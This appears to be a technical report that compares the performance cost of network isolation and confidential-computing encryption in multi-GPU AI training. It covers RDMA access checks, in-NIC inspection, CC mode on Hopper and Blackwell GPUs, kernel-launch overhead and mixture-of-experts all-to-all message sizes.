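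On two machines with a 100-gigabit link, the detour through the operating system reduced bandwidth by 1% for 32-kilobyte messages and by much more for very small ones. Planeta and colleagues then ran a suite of scientific programs across two servers in Microsoft's cloud, with 128 to 240 processes per program. The programs ran almost as fast as with normal RDMA, while some took twice as long with ordinary networking software on the same InfiniBand hardware. Much of the slowness of ordinary networking therefore seems to come from work such as copying data, and relatively little from entering the operating system.

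CoRD is a favourable case for software because it applied no rules and so measured only the overhead of the detour. Its network was also slow by current standards. A 32-kilobyte message takes 2.6 microseconds to send at 100 gigabits per second but only 0.33 microseconds at 800, which leaves much less time to hide a fixed delay.

Throughput falls steeply when software has to handle the contents of each message. Heer and colleagues had all 16 cores of a server processor encrypt RDMA traffic for comparison with their own network card. Even with gigabyte-sized transfers, the processor reached only about 3,600 megabytes per second, or 29% of the 100-gigabit link's capacity. It fell short partly because it had to keep checking whether new data had arrived. For access rules, Chen and colleagues report that Janus achieved up to 8.63 times the throughput of FreeFlow, which passes RDMA traffic through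 a layer of software on the host.

### Checks in switches and network cards

*Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) used a programmable switch to drop packets from unregistered connections. Operators don't have to change the network cards, operating systems or RDMA software. But a switch can inspect only the traffic that reaches it, so if two tenants share a server, their messages to each other have to travel out to the switch and back.

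Janus avoids that trip because it runs on a data processing unit inside the server. Chen and colleagues used NVIDIA's BlueField-3 and spread the packets across the 190 processor threads it makes available to user programs. On a 200-gigabit network, Janus ran at the link's full speed, and 99% of messages arrived within 4.33 microseconds. Chen and colleagues treat anything up to 5 microseconds as normal for RDMA. Latency was up to 63.1% lower than with Bedrock.

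These results took careful engineering. A data processing unit has several kinds of memory that differ in speed, and using them better raised the throughput of the checks by up to 7.32 times. A less careful version on the same hardware could easily have become a bottleneck.

The network card in *RoCE BALBOA* inspects the contents of packets as well as their headers. Heer and colleagues built it from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and tested it at 100 gigabits per second over ordinary data-centre switches. While the card processes a packet, a small neural network checks a copy of the contents for malicious programs. The check takes 44 nanoseconds for each 64-byte piece, less than the normal processing, so it doesn't delay the packet. Latency and throughput were about the same with the inspection on and off. This comparison directly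 measures the effect of an inline check, but only for transfers between two endpoints.

The inspection flagged 97.83% of packets that contained only malicious code, and 89.35% of malicious programs hidden in larger messages. Heer and colleagues trained it to distinguish such programs from text files, tables and images. Gradients and activations look like none of these, and a falsified gradient looks much like a genuine one, so operators can infer little from these detection rates about how well such a check would protect a training job.

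False alarms could also slow communication. When the card flags a packet, it can interrupt the host so that software can inspect the packet further. In the earlier example, eight accelerators combine 256 megabytes of gradients in a ring, together sending about 875,000 packets of 4,096 bytes. If the check wrongly flagged one packet in a million, 58% of these all-reduces would contain at least one false alarm, and the whole group would wait each time if software paused the transfer.

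Encryption on the same card added 25 nanoseconds and left throughput unchanged. The 2025 version encrypted each block of data separately, which is fast but turns identical blocks into identical ciphertext, revealing patterns. The version that Heer and colleagues presented at the OSDI conference in July 2026 uses AES in counter mode, which removes this weakness. Commercial network encryption has further overhead, such as key management and extra headers.

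In January 2026, NVIDIA announced BlueField Astra, a commercial design for its Vera Rubin servers. A BlueField-4 data processing unit holds the operator's policies and sends them over a dedicated connection to the network cards that carry the collectives. The cards enforce the policies in hardware. A tenant can use the cards to move data but cannot change their settings, even with full control of the server's operating system.

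This division of labour avoids a bottleneck. According to NVIDIA, the data processing unit has a network connection of 800 gigabits per second, whereas every compute tray has four paths of 1,600 gigabits per second each for traffic between accelerators. Sending all of that traffic through the data processing unit would cut the available bandwidth by seven-eighths. NVIDIA says enforcement runs at "line rate", the full speed of the link, but its two articles on the design contain no measurements of latency or of collectives with the policies on and off.

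### All-reduce and all-to-all with the checks on and off

No published study appears to compare all-reduce or all-to-all operations between accelerators with and without partition keys, VNIs or inline checks, though two experiments come close.

The first concerns virtual machines, which isolate tenants that share a server. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes running NVIDIA's all-reduce benchmark on servers with eight A100 GPUs, both directly on the hardware and inside virtual machines, over ordinary networking, RDMA and GPUDirect RDMA. After careful configuration, the virtual machines came close to the speed of the bare hardware. Other distributed training jobs generally lost less than 5%. IBM's engineers did not test rules about which machines may communicate.

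Watson and colleagues ran the second experiment, which used VNIs but tested inference instead of training. They split Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, across two nodes with four GPUs each and served it with and without a separate VNI. Both versions ran faster than two standard recipes. With its own VNI, the model produced about three times as many tokens per second as it did with the supercomputer centre's recommended settings, which Watson and colleagues call an accidental optimisation. When unrelated settings can triple the speed, a few per cent lost to isolation would be hard to spot. The model also used tensor parallelism across four GPUs and two pipeline stages, a layout that allows the all-reduces to stay inside each node. If they did, only the transfers between pipeline stages would have crossed the isolated network.

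Without direct tests, the delay can be estimated roughly from the ring formula. If a hardware check added 25 nanoseconds at each of the 254 steps in a ring of 128 members, it would add about 6 microseconds in total. The 256-megabyte all-reduce takes more than 3,000 microseconds even on a link of 150 gigabytes per second, so the check would lengthen it by about 0.2%. A delay of this size would also be hard to detect in an all-to-all, even though it sends many small messages.

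This estimate leaves out rare long delays, which hold up the whole group and become more likely as the group grows. Tests between two machines don't show how often such delays would occur in a large job, especially while operators are updating the rules or the card is short of fast memory. A noticeable slowdown on a thousand accelerators therefore remains possible.

### When isolation makes training faster

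Isolation can also mean performance isolation, which limits how much one job's traffic slows another job. This is separate from access control, which determines who may communicate, and a network can provide either without the other. Jobs in separate partitions may still compete for the same cable, and an attacker's packets may still get through even if the network shares its cables perfectly.

Khashab and colleagues measured the benefits of performance isolation in Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's Ethernet system for AI training. They all work at NVIDIA, and they chose the standard Ethernet configuration used for comparison. That configuration assigns each flow of data to a fixed path, so two large flows can share a link while other links are idle. A Spectrum-X switch instead chooses one of the least busy links for each packet. Spectrum-X network cards send data more slowly when they detect congestion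 that the switches cannot relieve.

Khashab and colleagues ran an all-to-all on 16 nodes in competition with a second all-to-all on 48 other nodes. An all-to-all running alone had peaked at 43 gigabytes per second on standard Ethernet and 49.3 on Spectrum-X. With both jobs running, the smaller job's bandwidth stayed below 10.93 gigabytes per second on standard Ethernet, a drop they put at about 80%. They saw almost no loss on Spectrum-X.

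They then trained a smaller proxy for DeepSeek-V3 on 16 randomly placed nodes in a cluster of Blackwell GPUs, while another 16 nodes flooded the network with RDMA traffic.

| Network | Step time alone | Step time with competing traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Ethernet | 735 ms | 1,180 ms |
| Spectrum-X | 667 ms | 668 ms |

Competing traffic made each step 1.6 times as long on standard Ethernet, which cut throughput by 38%, but made practically no difference on Spectrum-X. The background traffic was deliberately heavy, and a better-tuned Ethernet network might have lost less throughput, so other operators shouldn't expect exactly these gains. Still, the loss from uncontrolled traffic was far larger than any overhead measured for VNIs or hardware checks. Operators of shared clusters therefore have a reason to pay for performance isolation even if they aren't worried about attackers. But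 the test involved no access rules, so its gains come from a different feature than security checks and shouldn't be counted against their overhead.

Load balancing across the network doesn't help when two tenants compete inside the same network card. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *MTRDMA* on a 100-gigabit link. One tenant was sending data at 91.5 gigabits per second when another opened 100 queue pairs and began sending tiny messages. The first tenant's throughput fell to 3.3 gigabits per second, although the link as a whole was less than half full. The card keeps the details of active connections in a small, fast memory. The new connections had pushed out the first tenant's details, so the card had to fetch them again from the host for every packet.

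MTRDMA prevents this by limiting the number of queue pairs each tenant may open. In a similar attack, the victim lost 94.5% of its throughput without the limit and 0.08% with it. Checking the limit takes about 0.13 microseconds when a program asks for a new queue pair. In total, MTRDMA adds about 36 microseconds to the creation of each queue pair, so a job that opened 1,000 of them one after another would start about 36 milliseconds later. MTRDMA does nothing to a connection's traffic once the connection exists, and Wang and colleagues measured no loss of bandwidth.

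The check runs inside the tenant's own program, where a determined attacker could tamper with it. The operating system enforces a cruder limit as a backup, but Wang and colleagues describe MTRDMA as a way to contain resource use, not as a security boundary. A training job that occupies whole servers needs MTRDMA less because no other tenant shares its network cards.

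## What does encryption between accelerators in one server cost a training run?

Two studies trained dense models (models without experts) on real eight-GPU servers, and CC mode made their training steps 13 to 48% longer. An earlier study imitated the encryption in software and found steps up to 42 times as long on four GPUs. Most of the gap between these results comes from how each team encrypted the data, and some from how much computing the GPUs did between exchanges.

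### NVLink on Hopper and Blackwell

In CC mode, Blackwell servers encrypt NVLink traffic, but multi-GPU Hopper servers do not. On Hopper, one customer gets all eight GPUs in a server, an arrangement that *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) calls Protected PCIe. When NVIDIA announced Protected PCIe, it said it had left out NVLink encryption for better performance.

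Blackwell's links contain circuits that encrypt and decrypt at close to full speed, according to an answer in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The feature reached customers some time after the chips did. NVIDIA's 580-series driver allows only one B200 in each confidential virtual machine, according to its release notes, and a user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight B200s worked together under the 590 driver. Before then, researchers who wanted to measure encrypted traffic between GPUs had to imitate it.

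### Encryption in software

Lee and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, wrote AES-GCM as ordinary GPU programs that ran before and after every transfer of gradients. Encryption is easy to run in parallel, but each step of the authentication tag calculation depends on the result of the previous one. They therefore split the data into as many as 65,536 separate chains and computed their tags in parallel.

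The study used data parallelism to train two image classifiers (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101), two versions of the language model BERT, and two versions of GPT-2.

| GPUs | Least affected model | Most affected model | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 times as long (ResNet-50) | 16.8 times (GPT-2 Large) | Not given |
| 4 | 3.29 times (ResNet-50) | 42.4 times (GPT-2 Large) | 8.68 times |
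| 8 | Not given | 81.8 times (GPT-2 XL) | 16 times |

On four GPUs, GPT-2 XL's steps took 41.6 times as long, nearly as large a slowdown as GPT-2 Large's. Two models had slowdowns above 40 times and none was below 3.29, so an ordinary average would be at least 16. The published average of 8.68 is therefore probably a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high values.

The GPT-2 runs by Lee and colleagues were an unusually hard test because memory limits restricted each GPU to one training example per step, compared with 128 for BERT and 1,024 for ResNet. Each GPU therefore did little computing before it had to exchange about six gigabytes of gradients. With larger batches, the GPUs would have done more computing for the same amount of encryption.

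Lee and colleagues checked their emulation against real CC mode on one H100. Emulated and real training times differed by an average of 1.3% for BERT and GPT-2, and by 13 to 16% for the ResNets. Because a single GPU exchanges no gradients, the check covered only traffic between the processor and the GPU. They did not compare the encrypted traffic between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown, with real hardware.

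### Counting the encryptions

Lee and colleagues explain the slowdown by counting cryptographic operations. At each of the 2(*n* − 1) steps in a ring of *n* GPUs, a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, which makes 4(*n* − 1) operations. If a training step contains *k* all-reduces:

cryptographic operations per GPU = 4*k*(*n* − 1)

ResNet-50 needs five all-reduces per training step, so on four GPUs each one performs 60 operations. GPT-2 XL needs 142, which makes 1,704.

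The formula gives every operation equal weight, although the ring cuts the gradients into smaller chunks as it grows. Each chunk holds 1/*n* of the array, so the data that passes through the cipher on each GPU is 4(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the gradients, which never exceeds four times. Here are both quantities for GPT-2 XL, with all-reduces of 44 megabytes:

| GPUs | Operations per GPU | Size of each chunk | Data through the cipher on each GPU |
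|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 568 | 22 MB | 12.5 GB |
| 4 | 1,704 | 11 MB | 18.7 GB |
| 8 | 3,976 | 5.5 MB | 21.9 GB |

From two GPUs to four, the number of operations triples while the data grows by half, and Lee and colleagues found that the overhead tripled. From four GPUs to eight, GPT-2 XL's added time roughly doubled, from 40.6 to 80.8 times the length of an unprotected step, while the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.33 and the data by only 1.17. The overhead follows the number of operations, so an operation on a small chunk took almost as long as one on a large chunk. Start-up time and the serial part of the tag calculation would both have this effect, but a cipher limited only by its speed per byte would not.

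Each operation was also very slow. Unprotected steps took between 200 and 800 milliseconds in the two-GPU tests. If GPT-2 XL's steps took at least 200 milliseconds on four GPUs, encryption added at least eight seconds, or nearly five milliseconds for each of the 1,704 operations. On real H200s and B300s, Verma and Drean measured a fixed delay of 9 to 15 microseconds for an entire exchange, several hundred times less. The emulation is therefore weak evidence for the size of the slowdown on Blackwell, whose links have dedicated encryption circuits. It is more useful for showing that splitting the same traffic into more pieces takes longer when each piece adds a fixed delay.

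### Larger gradient buckets

PyTorch, the training software in these tests, collects gradients in a "bucket" and starts an all-reduce whenever the bucket is full. Smaller buckets let communication begin earlier but require more all-reduces. Lee and colleagues enlarged the buckets for GPT-2 XL on two GPUs. The last column multiplies their count of transfers by their figure for the overhead per transfer.

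| Bucket setting | Average all-reduce | Transfers | Cost per transfer (default = 1) | Total encryption cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44 MB | 145 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 MB | 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 36% |
| 200 MB | 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 22% |
| 400 MB | 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 10% |
| 800 MB | 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 15% |

Increasing the bucket size from the default 44 megabytes to 123 megabytes made each transfer take only 8% longer. A straight line through those two points suggests that about 95% of the transfer time at the default size doesn't depend on size. Beyond 400 megabytes, the tag calculation was already using all the available parallel hardware, and bigger buckets stopped helping.

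With 400-megabyte buckets, GPT-2 XL's encrypted training steps took 1.62 times as long as unprotected ones on two GPUs and about three times as long on four. The four-GPU figures are not quite consistent, because Lee and colleagues report that tuning made the encrypted run 7.31 times as fast, which would reduce a slowdown of 41.6 times to 5.7 rather than about three. They may have used a different baseline for one of the numbers.

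Bucket tuning should matter much less on real hardware. A delay of 12 microseconds per all-reduce adds 1.7 milliseconds over 142 all-reduces, which is under 1% of even a 200-millisecond training step. If the delay applied to each of the six communication steps in a four-GPU ring, the total would be about 10 milliseconds, or 5%. Larger buckets could remove most of that delay, at some risk of losing overlap between communication and computation.

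Encryption slowed GPT-2 XL training by just 21% on two GPUs under fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters and gathers the rest as needed. Lee and colleagues attribute the small slowdown to smaller exchanges. The smaller number of exchanges is a better explanation, because the method launched five collectives per step instead of 142, and it usually moves more data in total than one all-reduce, since it gathers the parameters twice and then combines the gradients.

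Replacing the encrypted ring with an encrypted tree made training steps 1.81 times as long on average. A GPU in the middle of the tree has to decrypt data from two others and encrypt the sum for a third, while the rest wait. Trees need fewer communication steps than rings in large groups, but with a slow cipher and only a few GPUs they can create a bottleneck.

### Fine-tuning on real hardware

Verma and Drean tested CC mode itself on two servers, one with eight H200s (Hopper chips) and one with eight B300s (Blackwell chips). They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 31B on the H200s and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the B300s. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, while LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added next to them.

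Full fine-tuning lost 18% of its throughput on the H200s and 21% on the B300s. LoRA lost 32% on the H200s and 30% on the B300s. Verma and Drean attribute LoRA's larger loss to its shorter steps. LoRA skips much of the computation but still has to launch GPU work, move data and coordinate the GPUs, so a similar overhead takes up a larger share of each step.

Their figures allow a rough test of this. If CC mode added the same number of seconds to both kinds of step, an unprotected LoRA step must have taken 63% as long as a full one on the B300s and 46% as long on the H200s. LoRA doesn't compute gradients for the frozen parameters, which cuts the arithmetic by about a third, so the B300 result fits well. On the H200s, either LoRA saved more time than that or CC mode added more seconds to a LoRA step than to a full one. Verma and Drean don't give the step times needed to tell which.

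Each training figure comes from one run with CC mode on and one with it off, and is the median over a stretch of steps after warm-up, usually 80 to 100. A single pair of runs can be misleading because, as Asad and Grunseid found, earlier programs can leave a GPU in a bad state when CC mode is on. One of their early tests showed a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%, so they restarted the machine before every later measurement. Nothing suggests that Verma and Drean's runs had this problem, but repeated runs would have made it easier to rule out.

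The virtual machine also used Intel's memory encryption when CC mode was on but not when it was off, so the losses include any slowdown on the processor's side. The same is true of Asad and Grunseid's tests.

### A dense model on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid trained an unpublished 41-billion-parameter dense model on eight B200s. They split the model across all eight with tensor parallelism, which requires frequent all-reduces. They used Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for large training runs, and kept the same machine and disks for both modes.

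The 13% increase in step time given earlier, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, was for training in bf16, a common 16-bit number format. In FP8, an 8-bit format meant to speed up arithmetic, step time rose from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds. A mixture-of-experts model slowed by about as much as the dense one did in bf16.

They also measured NVLink separately, on four of the B200s:

| Measurement | CC mode off | CC mode on |
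|---|---|---|
| All-reduce bandwidth | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s |
| Delay of a small write to another GPU | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs |

The paper lists the change in all-reduce bandwidth as −10%, but the change calculated from its own figures is −16%. Simple copies from one GPU to another lost 11 to 12% of their bandwidth when dedicated copy circuits moved the data, and 18% when the GPU's general processing units moved it.

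### The three studies in one unit

The table converts each result to the increase in step time. All the models in it are dense.

| Study | GPUs and model | Type of training | Increase in step time | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4, GPT-2 XL | Data parallel, default buckets | 4,060% | 98% |
| Lee and colleagues | 4, GPT-2 XL | Data parallel, 400 MB buckets | About 200% | 67% |
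| Lee and colleagues | 2, GPT-2 XL | Data parallel, 400 MB buckets | 62% | 38% |
| Lee and colleagues | 2, GPT-2 XL | Fully sharded | 21% | 17% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s, Gemma 4 31B | Full fine-tuning | 22% | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s, Gemma 4 31B | LoRA | 48% | 32% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s, Llama 3.3 70B | Full fine-tuning | 27% | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s, Llama 3.3 70B | LoRA | 42% | 30% |
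| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, 41B model | Tensor parallel, bf16 | 13% | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, 41B model | Tensor parallel, FP8 | 24% | 19% |

Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption, so their rows don't predict what a customer would lose on existing hardware. The remaining rows, from two studies on real hardware, range from 13 to 48%. The two studies used different models, chips and training software, so these numbers don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

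Both studies also come from companies that sell confidential computing, Tinfoil and Confidential.ai, which benefit if customers believe that the overhead is small or that expert tuning can make it small. Tinfoil nevertheless published losses of up to 32%, which are unlikely to help it sell its product. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* can't be used to check either study because it benchmarks only inference, where eight-GPU B300 servers lost 1 to 7.5% of their throughput.

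### How much of the dense step was communication?

A fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second makes the same all-reduce take 1.19 times as long, and the bf16 training step took 1.13 times as long. For slower all-reduces alone to explain the longer step, the step-time formula requires 1 + *f* × 0.19 = 1.13, which gives an exposed communication share *f* of about 0.7.

That is probably too high. Each GPU averaged 627 trillion operations per second over the unprotected step, so if it had computed for only 29% of the time, it would have had to run at about 2,200 trillion. *The Serialized Bridge* measured 1,574 trillion on a B300 for a large bf16 matrix multiplication with nothing else running. Even at that speed, the GPUs must have computed for at least 40% of the step, so *f* is at most 0.6. The waiting time would then have had to grow by at least 22%, and by more if the GPUs computed at a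 lower, more typical speed.

The bandwidth test is inconclusive because it used four GPUs, while the training run used eight. Also, when computation hides part of a collective's running time, the exposed part can grow proportionally more than the whole. Still, the estimate suggests that communication heavily limited the run and that something besides the measured loss of bandwidth may have slowed it.

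### Slower links or a toll on every operation?

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted collectives. Verma and Drean put more weight on the fixed overhead of starting each operation between GPUs, which applies whether or not the hardware encrypts NVLink.

The best evidence for the fixed overhead comes from Hopper. NVLink carries unencrypted data on the H200s, so encryption on the link cannot have caused their slowdown in CC mode. Small exchanges took 9 to 13 microseconds longer on the H200s, compared with 10 to 15 on the B300s, and full fine-tuning on the H200s lost 18% of its throughput. Large transfers kept 94% of their bandwidth on the H200s and 89% on the B300s, so encryption might account for about five percentage points of lost bandwidth on Blackwell, if the two generations are otherwise comparable.

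Whether the fixed delay or the lost bandwidth slows a transfer more depends on the transfer's size. At 150 gigabytes per second, a 12-microsecond delay and an 11% loss of bandwidth add the same amount of time to a transfer of about 15 megabytes. For larger transfers, the lost bandwidth adds more.

Asad and Grunseid's dense run was probably fairly large. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so their 13.95-second step must have covered roughly 280,000 tokens. If the model has 50 layers and processes 4,096 tokens at a time, each training step would contain about 14,000 all-reduces. A 12-microsecond delay on each all-reduce would add 0.17 seconds, less than a tenth of the 1.85 seconds that CC mode added. If the delay applied to each of the 14 steps in every ring all-reduce, it would total 2.3 seconds, more than the whole slowdown. But communication software divides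 large arrays into pieces so that successive steps overlap, which should hide most of that delay. Lower bandwidth therefore looks like the larger cause of this run's slowdown.

The FP8 result is harder to explain that way. CC mode added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step, nearly twice as much as in bf16, although Asad and Grunseid note that the format doesn't change the data in the collectives. Encrypting the same data should add about the same number of seconds, unless less of that time overlaps with computation. They suggest that FP8 shortens the step, so communication makes up a larger share of it, but without CC mode their FP8 step was slightly longer than the bf16 one. The version of FP8 they used records the largest recent values in each array, which takes extra small operations and can require extra small exchanges. If CC mode adds a fixed delay to each of these, that would explain some of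 the difference, but nobody has measured the delays.

It is hard to see where the time goes in a training step in CC mode. Gu and colleagues note that the most important steps in moving data and starting GPU work happen inside NVIDIA's closed software. CC mode also blocks NVIDIA's profiling tools, which record when each piece of GPU work starts and finishes, because those records could leak information about the protected data. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a development mode that keeps the encryption and the bounce buffers but allows access to the performance counters. Profiling one training step in that mode could show how much of the added time comes from large all-reduces and how much from small operations.

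### Kernel launches and CUDA graphs

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, and the CPU has to launch each one. Gu and colleagues traced how NVIDIA's software does this. It writes the commands into a queue and copies the kernel's settings and inputs into memory that both the CPU and GPU can read. The GPU then reads the settings and runs the kernel. A matrix multiplication may be one kernel and the addition after it another, so a training step needs hundreds to thousands of launches.

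CC mode encrypts this command path, and several measurements show that launches become much slower:

| Test | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| One launch, single B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs |
| One launch, B300 (Verma and Drean) | 7.4 µs | 26 µs |
| Launch and wait for the result, B300 (Verma and Drean) | 14 µs | 55 µs |

On Hopper, launches took only about twice as long. On Blackwell, the launch delay jumped when Verma and Drean went from one GPU to several, and they could not find the cause. Asad and Grunseid saw the same pattern, with about 31 microseconds per launch on eight GPUs.

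Slow launches don't always slow training, because the processor normally queues work ahead while the GPU is busy. For example, when eight GPUs split the multiplication of 4,096 tokens by an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, each GPU needs about 69 microseconds for its part at 1,000 trillion operations per second. In that time, the processor can issue two more launches at 26 microseconds each. Kernels that only add or rescale numbers may finish in a few microseconds, so a long run of them can leave the GPU idle. LoRA adds pairs of small matrix multiplications throughout the model, which may be another reason it lost more throughput than full fine-tuning.

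CUDA graphs reduce the number of launches by recording a fixed sequence of kernels once, so that the processor can start the whole sequence with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a synthetic program that imitates a language model generating text and needs about 181 launches per step. With separate launches, CC mode lengthened each step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. With the whole step in one graph, CC mode lengthened it from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, an increase of 4%.

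They conclude that the overhead equals the number of launches times about 12 microseconds. But their own test added 3.71 milliseconds over 181 launches, or about 20 microseconds each. The overhead still grows with the number of launches, but a prediction based on 12 microseconds could be far too low.

Training can use graphs too, if the sequence of kernels and the sizes of the arrays stay the same from step to step. The benefit is probably small for a large dense model whose kernels already keep the GPU busy, and larger for LoRA or small batches. Neither study compares training with and without graphs.

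### Addition in the switch

On Blackwell, CC mode also turns off multicast, which lets NVLink switches add up numbers during an all-reduce and send the total to every GPU at once. Hopper keeps multicast in CC mode because one customer has the whole server, including the switches, and the design lets the switches handle unencrypted data.

On Blackwell, the operator's software controls the shared switches. *The Serialized Bridge* points out that a customer can check the GPUs' signed reports but can't verify the program that sets up the switches or the routes it assigns them. If the switches could read and add the data, the customer would have to trust the operator with it. The stronger protection therefore requires disabling addition in the switches, and better drivers alone won't bring it back.

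Besides sending more data, the GPUs then have to do the additions themselves, which makes communication harder to overlap with computation. Some kernels may not run at all in CC mode, because they depend on a separate method in NVIDIA's communication library for using multicast directly. Asad and Grunseid describe one that combines an all-reduce with the calculation that follows it. Without multicast, the software fell back to slower separate kernels. A version that uses ordinary GPU memory restored the combined kernel, although the switch still didn't do the addition.

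No published test isolates the slowdown from losing multicast. With four GPUs, a ring sends 1.5 times as much data as an all-reduce in the switch. If Asad and Grunseid's unprotected all-reduce had gained the full benefit of the switch, CC mode should have made it take at least 1.5 times as long, even before encryption. With CC mode on, it took only 1.19 times as long, so the unprotected test either didn't use the switch for addition or gained little from it. An eight-GPU training run might gain more from the switch and so lose more under CC mode. NVIDIA's inference benchmark may also miss some of this slowdown, because its baseline left out symmetric memory, an option for faster collectives. A run with CC mode off and addition in the switch disabled would separate the effect of losing that feature from the effect of encryption.

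### What software tuning recovers

Most of the evidence on tuning comes from inference, where Asad and Grunseid's fix for blocking copies nearly eliminated the loss on a single GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, disabling a feature meant to overlap copies with other work recovered 57% of the lost throughput on a B300. Because copies wait for each other in CC mode, trying to overlap them only adds time.

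Training programs make fewer of these copies, but many read the loss from the GPU after each step, and all load new text. *The Serialized Bridge* measured one type of small copy, which also reserves new memory each time, at 1.39 milliseconds in CC mode and 0.03 milliseconds without it. One such copy barely affects a 14-second step, but a program that made a thousand per step and waited for each would add more than a second.

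Copies from the processor to the GPU are usually faster from "pinned" memory, which the operating system does not move, so the GPU can fetch the data directly. In CC mode, pinned copies can be slower than ordinary ones. On Verma and Drean's B300s, CC mode cut pinned copies from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11, and ordinary copies only from 19.2 to 15. It therefore makes sense to test ordinary memory first for training jobs that regularly move parameters or other large arrays between the processor and the GPUs.

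CC mode can even slow pure computation if the software picks a slower kernel. Some programs time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, but CC mode restricts the usual timer, which can then return negative values. Asad and Grunseid replaced it with another clock on the GPU, and NVIDIA made the same change in its inference software.

Tensor parallelism over fewer GPUs is another option. When Asad and Grunseid served a model on four GPUs instead of eight, the loss from encryption fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and the four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens per second as the eight. Training needs much more memory than inference, so a large model may not fit on four GPUs. If it does fit, two groups of four can each hold a copy of the model and combine their gradients once per update, which replaces some of the frequent all-reduces with a few larger ones.

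Asad and Grunseid describe the 10 to 13% loss in eight-GPU training as a hardware limit that software can't remove. They didn't test that claim by tuning the training run, and their FP8 result shows that a change of settings can nearly double the overhead. Verma and Drean used a general fine-tuning program and report no CC-specific changes to it, so some of their 18 to 32% may be recoverable. An operator with a well-tuned dense model on eight Blackwell GPUs could plan for a 13% increase in step time, or about 27% with standard software, and measure before relying on either figure.

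## Why does all-to-all traffic in mixture-of-experts training respond differently?

CC mode disables in-switch addition, which an all-to-all hardly needs. But an all-to-all's messages shrink as the group grows, so a fixed delay on each message matters more. In the only published test on real hardware, CC mode lengthened the training step of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model by 11%. That test used eight GPUs in one server, whereas large MoE models often spread their experts over several servers.

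### One token's route

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model in which the router in each MoE layer chooses from 256 experts spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Each token is represented at this point as a list of 7,168 numbers.

1. The router scores the experts and picks eight of them, on at most four servers.
2. The token's GPU converts the numbers to an 8-bit format, which makes 7,168 bytes, and sends one copy over InfiniBand to each chosen server. The copy arrives at the GPU that has the same position in that server as the sender.
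3. The receiving GPU forwards the copy over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts.
4. The experts' results travel back the same way in a 16-bit format, at 14,336 bytes each. GPUs add results together along the route, which saves traffic between servers.
5. The original GPU adds up what it receives and passes the token to the next layer.

If InfiniBand and NVLink were encrypted separately, a forwarded token would be encrypted and decrypted twice on the way out and twice more on the way back.

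### How large is each message?

Suppose each of *P* GPUs holds *T* tokens, each token has *h* numbers of *b* bytes, and the router picks *k* experts per token. If the tokens spread evenly:

message from one GPU to another = *T* × *k* × *h* × *b* / *P*

DeepSeek-V3 was trained mostly on sequences of about 4,096 tokens. If each GPU handles one sequence at a time, a dispatch message is 4,096 × 8 × 7,168 × 1 / 64 bytes, or 3.7 megabytes. A combine message is twice as large because the results use two bytes per number instead of one.

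The formula assumes that a GPU sends a separate copy of a token to every expert. *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026) explains that existing systems typically send one copy to each device, and experts on the same device share it. With *E* experts in total, the chance that a particular GPU needs a given token is:

1 − C(*E* − *E*/*P*, *k*) / C(*E*, *k*)

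C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Multiplying this chance by *T* × *h* × *b* gives the message size without duplicates. The table applies both formulas to DeepSeek-V3's dispatch.

| GPUs in the group | Messages each GPU sends | Size with one copy per expert | Size with one copy per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 29.4 MB | 19.4 MB |
| 16 | 15 | 14.7 MB | 12.0 MB |
| 32 | 31 | 7.3 MB | 6.7 MB |
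| 64 | 63 | 3.7 MB | 3.5 MB |
| 256 | 255 | 0.9 MB | 0.9 MB |

Removing duplicate copies of a token sent to the same GPU cuts the data by a third in a group of eight GPUs but by only 4% in a group of 64, where two of a token's experts rarely share a GPU. With duplicates removed, going from eight GPUs to 64 makes each message about 5.5 times smaller, but each GPU sends nine times as many messages.

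NVIDIA timed unencrypted dispatches for a model with the same width, sequence length and number of experts on GB200, a Blackwell system that can connect 72 GPUs by NVLink. The next table adds to these times a hypothetical delay of 12 microseconds, close to the delays measured in CC mode, either once per dispatch or once per message with no overlap.

| GPUs in the group | Measured dispatch time | 12 µs once | 12 µs for every message |
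|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 391 µs | +3% | +21% |
| 16 | 578 µs | +2% | +31% |
| 32 | 612 µs | +2% | +61% |
| 64 | 675 µs | +2% | +112% |

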